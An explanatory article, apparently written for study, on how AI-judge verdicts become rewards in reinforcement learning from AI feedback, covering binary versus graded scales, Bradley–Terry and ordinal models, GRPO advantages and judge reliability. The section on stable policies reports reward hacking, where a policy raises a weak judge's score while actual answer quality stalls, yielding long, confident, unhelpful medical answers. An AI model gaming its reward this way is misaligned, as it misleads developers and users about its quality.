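# Binary and graded rewards in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

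## How an AI judge's verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on rewards from another AI model. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. A second language model, the judge, grades the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with high grades more likely. Papers also call the judge a verifier or an auto-rater.

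The method descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, train a second model to predict human preferences, then optimise the first model against those predictions. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, replaced part of the human work with an AI evaluator, which used a short list of written principles to pick the better of two answers. The resulting assistant learned to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm.

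Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human preference labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Human raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of its starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the RLHF policy, a difference that was not statistically significant. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

AI judges are most useful where no simple program can check an answer. If a maths problem has a known solution, a few lines of code can compare the policy's result with it. But a question about a patient's symptoms has many acceptable answers, and the quality of an answer depends on several things.

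### One prompt through the loop

Suppose a training prompt asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a drug for high blood pressure. The policy writes four responses, which differ because its word choice is partly random. One explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, and tells the reader to ask a pharmacist. Two vaguely mention a risk. The last says there is nothing to worry about.

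The judge receives the prompt, a response and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, which is a single output answering one question about that response. On a scale from 0 to 10, its verdicts on four responses might be 9, 6, 6 and 3. The training algorithm uses these numbers as rewards, making the first response more likely and the last one less likely. The judge may write a long critique before grading, but in the usual setup the algorithm receives only the number. The slightly altered policy then answers the next batch of prompts.

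Real runs use larger groups. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled sixteen responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, as the judge, and their medical dataset had about 20,000 prompts.

### Two routes from verdict to reward

The older method puts a reward model between the judge and the policy. The judge compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lee and colleagues prompted the judge to answer "1" or "2" and used the probabilities it gave the two answers as labels, such as 0.6 against 0.4. Judges tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. They then trained the reward model on these labels. The reward model gives any single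 response a continuous score, and its training pushes the scores of the two responses apart until the difference between them reproduces the judge's preference. During reinforcement learning, only the reward model scores the policy's responses.

On the direct route there is no reward model, and the judge scores each response as training goes on. Lee and colleagues had the judge rate responses from 1 to 10, but they did not simply take the grade it was most likely to print. They multiplied each grade by the probability the judge gave it and added up the products:

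$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. A judge that assigns 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 yields a reward of 7.4, so a ten-grade scale can still produce a continuous reward. Other researchers use the integer itself. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) did this in *ODRPO* with a judge that gave whole numbers from 1 to 10. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge can evaluate a single response or compare several in pairs or longer lists.

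A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began, so it becomes less reliable as the policy's writing changes. The direct route avoids this problem. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, human raters preferred the directly trained policy 60% of the time over one trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size. However, the direct route requires a call to the judge for every response, and Patel and colleagues note that such calls often cost more than generating the responses.

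The choice of route also changes how the judge's scale affects the policy. A reward model produces continuous scores even when it is trained on binary labels. On the direct route, if researchers use the grade the judge prints, the policy's rewards take only the values on the judge's scale.

### From rewards to an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which much of the work on AI judges now uses. The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the whole group of responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

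$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The advantage says how strongly the update reinforces or discourages a response. In the ibuprofen example the mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 2.12, so the four advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update raises the probability of the first response, lowers that of the last, and gets no push in either direction from the two in the middle. Every word of a response receives the same advantage, including the sensible sentences in a bad answer.

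The advantages depend only on the order and relative spacing of the grades, so they would be the same if the judge took one point off every grade or doubled every grade. If the judge could only pass or fail responses, and passed everything it would have rated 6 or better, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0. The three passing responses would each get an advantage of +0.58 and the failing one −1.73, so the vague answers would earn as much reinforcement as the good one. If all four had passed, the policy would have learned nothing from the group, since, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, the update depends on the spread of rewards inside the group.

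Some versions leave out the division. Lambert describes one, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the mean, because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the responses succeed or nearly all fail. Both versions need less computation than the earlier standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO usually trains an additional model, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, while GRPO uses the group's average instead. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping rule, which limits how much changing a response's probability can improve the training objective in one round of updates.

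Most implementations also hold the policy near its starting point. They do so with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The full objective is then to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the divergence, one samples responses from the policy and averages the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give them. It is zero when the models behave identically, and it becomes large when the policy often writes text that the frozen copy would almost never produce. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04, with 64 responses per question.

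The penalty exists because the reward is only an estimate of quality, and a policy that moves far from its starting point has more opportunity to exploit the estimate's errors. According to Lambert, a stronger penalty reduces that exploitation but may require more training steps. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025), by contrast, removed the penalty to let the policy explore more freely. A fair comparison of two reward scales therefore has to use the same penalty in both runs.

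### Two senses of granularity

A binary reward has two possible values. A continuous reward can take any value in a range, like the output of a reward model. Ordinal labels fall between the two. They have an order but no known distances between them, such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) lists several sets of labels that judges can use to compare two responses: a plain choice between the two, a choice with "tie" or "unclear" added, and graded preferences.

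A rating from 0 to 10 is closer to an ordinal label than to a measurement. Going from 3 to 6 may not be the same improvement as going from 6 to 9, but the GRPO formula treats the two as equal.

A verdict's grade resolution is the number of distinct values it can take, such as two for pass/fail or eleven for a rating from 0 to 10. The number of verdicts that go into one reward also varies. Many recent systems give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the prompt, and ask for a verdict on each criterion. For the ibuprofen question, one criterion might be "mentions the effect on blood pressure". An aggregation rule, usually a weighted sum, then combines the verdicts into a single reward. Gunjal and colleagues used between seven and twenty criteria per prompt.

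"Granularity" can refer to either number, and the two are easy to confuse:

| What the judge returns | Verdicts per response | Grades per verdict | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass/fail verdict | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One five-point rating | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| One rating from 0 to 10 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Ten pass/fail criteria, equal weights | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Ten criteria rated 0 to 10, equal weights | 10 | 11 | 101 |

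If a reward depends only on how many of ten pass/fail criteria a response meets, it can take eleven values. A reward built from binary verdicts can therefore be finer than a five-point rating. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes binary checklists as easy to aggregate but coarse, though "coarse" fits the individual items better than the total.

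Two rewards with the same number of levels are not necessarily equivalent. A 7 on a single scale is the judge's overall impression, while a 7 from ten pass/fail criteria counts the criteria passed, so two responses can both score 7 by passing different ones.

Suppose a policy trained on a ten-item checklist beats one trained on a single rating from 1 to 10. The two setups differ in how finely the judge grades, how many verdicts it gives and what instructions it sees, and any of these could explain the result. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of how finely the judge grades. They keep the criteria and the weighted sum the same, and change only whether the judge answers each criterion with true or false or with a number from 0 to 10.

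### What a stable policy would be

The judge's score, whatever its form, is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the quality the developers want. To check whether that quality has improved, researchers compute a reference reward, a more trusted score that is not used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three stronger models from different companies to compute the reference reward, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed that it was. They treat the panel as a better judge, but not an infallible one.

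Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, occurs when the proxy reward rises while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Lambert explains that an over-optimised policy, by contrast, gets better at what the score measures even on new prompts, but the score measures the wrong thing. A common result is a long, confident answer that doesn't help the user.

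Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The proxy reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The question is which verdicts, and how many, produce a policy that stays good over long training. Papers often answer that one reward is more "stable" than another, but the word has several meanings. It can mean that runs with different random seeds produce similar results. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a small policy averaged 0.400 on a science benchmark after training on 0-to-10 verdicts and 0.371 after training on true/false verdicts. The standard deviation across the runs with 0-to-10 verdicts was 0.071, more than twice the gap, so the difference alone is little evidence that either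 kind of verdict is better.

Stability can also mean training without sudden swings or collapses. Patel and colleagues use this sense when they warn that one stray grade shifts the mean and standard deviation of its group, which changes the advantage of every other response in it. A stricter meaning is that the gains also appear when scored by a judge that was not used in training.

A policy can pass the easier tests and fail this one. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge, the training reward was at or near its highest at the last checkpoint, long after the panel's score had stopped improving, and the training curve showed no sign of the problem. Zhang and colleagues measure a judge's repeatability by asking it the same question several times, but this might not reveal the problem either, because a judge can make the same mistake on every call.

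## Turning ordinal labels into numbers

A judge that calls one response "slightly better" than another has ranked the two, but a training algorithm needs numbers. Developers choose the rule that converts labels into numbers, and that rule determines how far apart the numbers are.

### Pairwise choices

The usual rule for pairwise labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score $r$ and links the scores to the chance that one response beats another:

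$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, two points 88%, and three points 95%. These chances depend only on the lead, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change them. In the model, win rates determine the leads, so a response that wins 88% of its comparisons has twice the lead of one that wins 73%.

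To fit the scores, training minimises a loss for every pair. With $z$ for the label and $\Delta$ for the first response's lead, the loss is

$$-z \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - z) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

A hard label sets $z$ to 1 or 0. The loss then keeps falling as the lead grows, so no finite lead minimizes it. In practice the scores stay finite because the reward model has to fit many pairs at once, including similar pairs with opposite labels. A soft label sets $z$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is then lowest at a finite lead. That lead is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, when $z = 0.6$, and about 2.2 points when $z = 0.9$.

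*Constitutional AI* was an early test of hard and soft labels. The researchers used the judge's normalised probabilities for the two responses as soft labels, which gave much better results than hard ones. They suspected that the judge's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave with 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

The judge's probabilities were poorly calibrated when it reasoned step by step before answering. It usually named the winner in its reasoning, and the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. Clamping them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, but a range of 40% to 60% helped more, and the researchers used it for the final models. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, capping a 99% label at 60% reduces the target reward difference from 4.6 to 0.41. If nearly all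 the raw probabilities were extreme, most clamped labels would be exactly 40% or 60%. The labels would then be almost as binary as hard labels, and the improvement would have come from moving the two values closer together.

Lee and colleagues also had the judge explain its reasoning before choosing. They added the explanation to a second prompt and used that prompt to get the soft label. When they checked the judge against human choices, they rounded each soft label to the likelier answer, so a 51% preference counted the same as a 99% one. A judge can therefore score well on this check even if its probabilities, which set the distances in training, are very inaccurate.

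A judge's probability can also be a poor measure of how much better one response is. A judge may be 99% sure that a response without a typo is better than the same response with one. The soft label is then 0.99, and training aims for the same margin as it would for a pair in which one response contains dangerous medical advice.

### Degrees of preference

Annotators can also mark how much better a response is, but developers often discard that information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four degrees of preference, then merged the top two and dropped the rest. The paper proposes keeping every label and assigning it a number from 0 to 1. A three-level scale becomes 0, 0.5 and 1, and a five-level scale might become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These values replace $z$ in the Bradley–Terry loss, which is otherwise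 unchanged.

Their one assumption is that the labels are right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The probability on the right is the share of the population that would prefer the first response. Any single label $Z$ may be wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. To make that assumption more plausible, the researchers suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

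Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. Binary labels satisfy the condition if they come out as 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise, which gives them a variance of 0.16. On the three-level scale, a mix of 60% ones and 40% halves has the same average and a variance of 0.06. On the five-level scale, a mix of 80% "slightly better" and 20% "better" brings the variance down to 0.01. All three scales lead to the same scores if the data are unlimited, because the loss is linear in the label. With limited data the finer scale is less noisy. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this: under their condition, graded labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. (Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and lower values give better guarantees on new data.)

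In one experiment, researchers used a large existing reward model to estimate a preference probability for every pair of responses in a public dataset. They drew binary, three-level and five-level labels from those probabilities and trained small reward models on each set. Adding a middle value to the binary labels produced most of the improvement on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs from outside the training data. A one-billion-parameter Llama model picked the better response 76.7% of the time when trained on binary labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with three levels and gained almost nothing more from five.

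However, the labels were constructed to meet the condition, and a real judge's labels may not meet it. For example, a judge might give the first response a 60% chance of being better. If it always outputs the more likely answer, it will choose the first response every time, and the average label will be 1 instead of 0.6. Adding more levels would not remove that kind of error.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that avoids fixing the values in advance. It starts from three common ways of using strength labels, all of which depend on hand-picked numbers. The first requires a larger margin for stronger labels. The developers of Llama 2 tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". The second multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, and the third uses soft labels such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and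 0.65.

Afsharrad and colleagues treat the problem as ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. They place thresholds $\zeta$ along the line of possible leads, and each label corresponds to the stretch between two neighbouring thresholds. The probability of label $k$ is

$$P(k \mid \Delta) = \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - \Delta)$$

where $\zeta_{k-1}$ and $\zeta_k$ are the lower and upper ends of its stretch. Seven labels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better", need six thresholds. Put them at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and let the first response lead by one point. An annotator then answers "slightly better" 24% of the time, "better" 26%, "significantly better" 12% and "tie" 20%, and prefers the other response in the remaining 18% of cases. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together until these probabilities match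 the labels in the data. If annotators save "significantly better" for lopsided pairs, its threshold moves outward.

The method needs a penalty on large thresholds. Once the scores put every training pair in the correct interval, doubling all the scores and thresholds makes the model more confident and lowers the loss, so without a penalty the scores and thresholds would keep growing. The best version also made the thresholds symmetric around zero, so that the intervals for "slightly better" and "slightly worse" had the same width.

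Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on three base models, two training sets and two benchmarks, using a single random seed. The mirrored version had the best average score in seven of the twelve comparisons, and one of the hand-set rules won four of the other five. The results support learned thresholds as a good default, but they do not show a dependable advantage over a well-chosen margin.

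The evidence is stronger on predicting the degree of preference. On 448 held-out pairs, the mirrored version predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained with the hand-set rules, with thresholds fitted afterwards, predicted the exact label at most 16.1% of the time. The thresholds also compensate for consistent errors in the labels. When the researchers shifted every training label by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. A judge that exaggerates every preference by one level might therefore do little damage with this method.

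They also report smaller mistakes. When the reward model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 0.50 points higher on average, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Some of that drop is probably a change of scale, since the penalty on thresholds also holds down the scores. The number of mistakes, which does not depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

### The most likely grade and the average grade

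A judge that rates one response at a time also has a distribution over labels, even though it prints only one. Suppose it rates two answers to the ibuprofen question, with these probabilities for each grade:

| | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 7 | 7.4 |
| Response B | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 7 | 6.1 |

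If the reward is the most likely grade, A and B tie, and training does not push the policy toward answers like A. The probability-weighted mean puts A ahead by 1.3 points. A third option is to sample a grade from the judge's probabilities. The average over many samples approaches the probability-weighted mean, but a single sample is noisy, and B would beat A about 5% of the time.

Lee and colleagues computed their direct rewards as means of this kind, then rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, a mean of 7.4 on their scale from 1 to 10 becomes 0.42.

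*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds a reward model around the whole distribution. The model assigns a probability to every grade from 1 to 9, and its training data say only which of two responses people preferred. The chance that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected one $y_r$ is the chance that a grade drawn for the first exceeds a grade drawn for the second:

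$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s \mid x, y_c) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p(t \mid x, y_r)$$

For A and B in the table, this is 68%, and the 27% chance of equal grades counts against A. Training raises this figure by moving probability towards high grades for chosen responses and low grades for rejected ones.

This formula uses only the order of the grades, so replacing 1 to 9 with any other increasing numbers gives the same result. But training a policy requires a single reward per response. The researchers use the weighted mean of the grades, which treats them as evenly spaced.

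The researchers tested both choices on a model with 32 billion parameters. Replacing their training formula with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered performance by 1.1% to 2.1% across benchmarks. Using the most likely grade instead of the mean lowered it by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because of the many ties. The method a developer uses to read the grade can evidently matter more than the reward model's training formula.

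Using the mean as the reward gives a response with even chances of a 2 and an 8 the same reward as one certain to get a 5, although reasonable annotators may disagree about the first. The method also requires access to the judge's probabilities, which are not available for some commercial models. If the judge writes a critique first, it may put nearly all its probability on one grade, as happened with pairwise choices in *Constitutional AI*. The mean is then close to the printed grade, and recovering the judge's uncertainty requires sampling several critiques of the same response.

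### Equal steps

Using either the printed grade or the weighted mean treats every step on the scale as equal in value. For example, two policies might answer medical questions and be graded from 1 to 5, where a 2 means the answer contains a dangerous error, a 3 means it is safe but incomplete, and a 5 means it is excellent. The cautious policy always gets a 3, while the uneven one gets a 2 half the time and a 5 the other half.

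| Policy | Grades | Mean with values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean with values 0, 1, 6, 8, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | always 3 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Uneven | half 2, half 5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

With equal steps between grades, the uneven policy scores higher. The right-hand column keeps the grades in the same order but makes the step from dangerous to safe the largest, and the cautious policy scores higher. The judge's grades are the same in both columns, so they can't be used to decide which column is correct.

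The spacing between values can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose three responses to one prompt get a 2, a 3 and a 5. Under GRPO with equal steps, the middle response has an advantage of −0.27, so the update makes it less likely. With the values in the right-hand column, its advantage is +0.09, so the update makes it more likely.

A single pass/fail verdict has only one step, so there is no relative spacing to choose. GRPO advantages are the same whatever two numbers stand for pass and fail, provided the pass value is higher. The judge's threshold for passing still matters. Adding up several binary verdicts makes spacing a choice again, because someone has to decide how many points each criterion is worth. Merging fine scores into a few levels also requires choosing the spacing, as does replacing a rating with cumulative questions such as "is it at least a 3?"

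### Judge reliability on different scales

Careful spacing between grades is wasted if the judge would grade the same response differently on the next call. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports how well judges agreed with themselves over three runs, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.8. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, Llama 3.1 reached 0.265 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.507. Judges did better on summaries, but their consistency depended on which quality they were grading. DeepSeek-R1 was fairly consistent about coherence and very inconsistent about fluency.

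Developers can control much of this variation through temperature, the setting that determines how randomly a model picks its words. A temperature of 0 makes a model nearly deterministic. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading with eleven judges, a temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated grades. Lowering it to 0 made the judges more consistent but no less harsh or lenient, and their average grades moved by at most 9 points out of 1,000. The best judge's error was smaller than the disagreement between two trained human raters on only one of four sets of essays. The researchers conclude that repeating a biased judgment only makes the estimate of the wrong score more precise.

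Few studies change the scale itself. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, varied the number of grades. They used a model from educational testing that resembles ordinal regression, with thresholds that divide a hidden quality into grades. The difference is that it describes one response at a time:

$$P(Y \ge k \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)\big)$$

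Here $\theta$ is the quality of the response, $\beta_k$ is the threshold for grade $k$, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the judge separates good responses from bad ones. The researchers gave each judge four slightly different wordings of the same prompt and fitted the model to the grades. They then computed reliability, the share of variation in the estimated quality that is not estimation error.

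Seven judges rated dialogues for naturalness, coherence and engagement. Their reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale, from 0.90 to 0.95 on a five-point scale, and from 0.81 to 0.97 on a seven-point scale. Seven points brought no consistent gain over five. Moving from three points to five looks useful, but reliability could rise even if the judges' understanding stayed the same, because more grades give the statistical model more information.

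Choi and colleagues also point out that judges can leave part of a scale unused. One judge may give all five grades while another effectively gives only 3, 4 and 5. The second judge's verdicts then have a grade resolution of three, even if its instructions define five grades.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one rater is consistently harsher, even if both rank the items the same way.

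| Scale | Agreement among judges | Agreement between judges and people | Average gap, as share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The judges agreed with each other about equally well on all three scales, but slightly more on the scale where they agreed least with people, so agreement among judges is a poor guide to which scale to use. The 0-to-5 scale was closest to human scores on four of the six benchmarks, while the 0-to-10 scale did best on MT-Bench and the 0-to-100 scale did best on a test of sentence similarity.

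Li and colleagues varied the range of the numbers but did not fix the number of grades, since a judge could give a fractional score on any scale, such as 3.7 out of 5. Their result therefore does not show that six grades work better than eleven. The task also affected agreement with people far more than the scale did. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for MT-Bench, a gap about eight times as large as the one between the best and worst scales overall.

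Some judges also rated responses differently when the scale changed. Li and colleagues converted all scores to a common range and measured how well each judge's scores agreed across the three scales. Agreement averaged 0.958 on moral choices and 0.740 on MT-Bench, where it was only 0.479 for the small model Mistral-7B. For such a judge, an experiment that changes the scale may also change which responses the judge rates higher.

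### Trade-offs between prompts

Even a perfectly consistent judge might not provide enough information. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that comparisons between responses cannot identify the best model, because training involves trade-offs between prompts. They ran direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model, and found that 27% of the prompts they tracked had a higher loss than at the start. The policy had traded worse performance on some prompts for better performance on others, and the data did not include which prompts mattered.

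The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. The first model gives the better medical answer, and the second writes the better poem. Two developers agree about which answer and which poem are better, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their pairwise labels are identical, so any algorithm that uses only the labels must choose the same model for both developers, and that choice is wrong for one of them.

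The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one response is than another from how often people prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum object that the model assigns the same value to removing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous health advice, because nearly everyone will prefer the corrected response in both cases. They also reject ordinary rating scales, since a 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a 1.

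Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs and trained policies to reproduce them. In a small test, annotators also said which of two whole models they preferred. Training on the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for DPO. In a full training run, the two methods ranked held-out pairs about equally well, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When the researchers weighted pairs by the amounts people offered, the new method did better, at 56.7% against 52.8%. It did worse on pairs that differed only in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, as one would expect if training had shifted toward more important prompts. However, the amounts were hypothetical and came from people, and an AI judge might name a price without weighing one prompt against another.

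Ordinal regression offers a partial answer because graded labels carry more information than the plain choices the proof covers. If annotators call the spelling fix "slightly better" and the medical fix "significantly better", the thresholds of Afsharrad and colleagues will place the two at different distances without assuming that the steps between labels are equal. The distances still depend on how consistently annotators use the labels, because the model measures distance relative to the randomness of their answers. The top label also has no upper limit, so two developers might call both a medical fix and a legal fix "significantly better" while disagreeing about which matters more, and the original proof then applies again.

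*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) still uses only order, but it ranks the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains the reward model to give the preferred response a larger lead in score when the preference is stronger. The ranking can come from indirect signs of strength, such as how quickly an annotator answered. Because some annotators are faster than others, the method ranks comparisons only within similar groups, such as those judged by one annotator. In simulations, it matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues note that under reasonable assumptions such rankings determine the scores up to a linear transformation, which fixes the relative distances between them.

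Ranking comparisons by how much each improvement matters weakens the claim that ordinal data can never settle trade-offs. The proof covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, while such a ranking can show whether fixing a medical error matters more than fixing a spelling error. Response times mean little for an AI judge, but a developer could ask it directly which of two improvements matters more.

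The training algorithm may discard differences in reward scale between prompts. Suppose two responses to a medical prompt earn rewards of 0 and 100, and two responses to a spelling prompt earn 0 and 0.2. Standard GRPO subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so both prompts produce advantages of −1 and +1. To make the medical prompt count for more, the developer would have to use the version that only subtracts the mean, or weight the prompts separately.

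## What the optimiser does with coarse and fine rewards

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. A pass/fail judge often gives all of these responses the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, whereas a judge with a fine scale almost always scores some of them differently, even when they are equally good.

### When every verdict agrees

Suppose each response to a prompt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. All the verdicts in a group of $G$ responses then agree with probability

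$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Such a group teaches the policy nothing. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

| Pass rate | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

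A pass rate of 10% gives the same figures as 90%, because a group whose responses all fail is as uninformative as one whose responses all pass. Responses in a larger group are less likely to all get the same reward, but the developer pays for every extra response and judge call.

The average pass rate over a dataset can hide how often groups tie. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 99% and the other half 1%, the average is 50%, yet 92% of groups of eight tie. Pass rates also rise as the policy improves, so a pass mark that separated good responses from bad ones at the start may later let nearly everything through.

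More grades help only if the judge uses them. A judge that rates from 0 to 10 but gives a 7 to nine responses in ten will give all the responses in a group of eight the same score about 43% of the time, as often as a pass/fail judge with a 90% pass rate.

When pass/fail verdicts differ, the rarer verdict gets the larger advantage. If a fraction $q$ of the group passes, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

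A single pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. With four passes and four failures, each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

The rule used to combine several verdicts into one reward can make ties far more common. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about heart problems. Their judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of up to 25 criteria in a rubric. Using the verdicts on 6,000 responses, six from each of 1,000 training steps, the researchers calculated the rewards that eight different rules would have given.

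The all-or-nothing rule rewarded a response only if it met every positive criterion and committed none of the listed faults. It gave a non-zero reward to 21 of the 6,000 responses, while a rule with partial credit rewarded 62.2% of them. The 21 responses can belong to at most 21 groups, so at least 979 of the 1,000 updates would have given the policy nothing to learn from. One response that received no reward had a normalised rubric score of 0.92. The researchers did not train a policy on the all-or-nothing reward, but it seems unlikely that one would have made much progress.

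Both rules use binary verdicts, so the sparsity comes from how the verdicts are combined, not from how finely each criterion is graded. If a response has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of eighteen criteria, it meets all eighteen 15% of the time. At 70% per criterion, it does so 0.2% of the time.

However, partial credit did not guarantee a good policy. On 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.2% with Ahmadi and colleagues' best reward, but only to 39.6% with an ordinary weighted sum of the verdicts, which also gives partial credit. They attribute part of the gap to a bonus for prompts with long rubrics, but their version of GRPO cancels this bonus. The bonus was intended to produce larger updates on harder prompts, but it multiplies all six rewards for a prompt by the same number, which drops out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.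 The gap must have another cause, such as how the rewards weigh criteria and penalise faults, or chance differences between training runs.

### Breaking ties with noise

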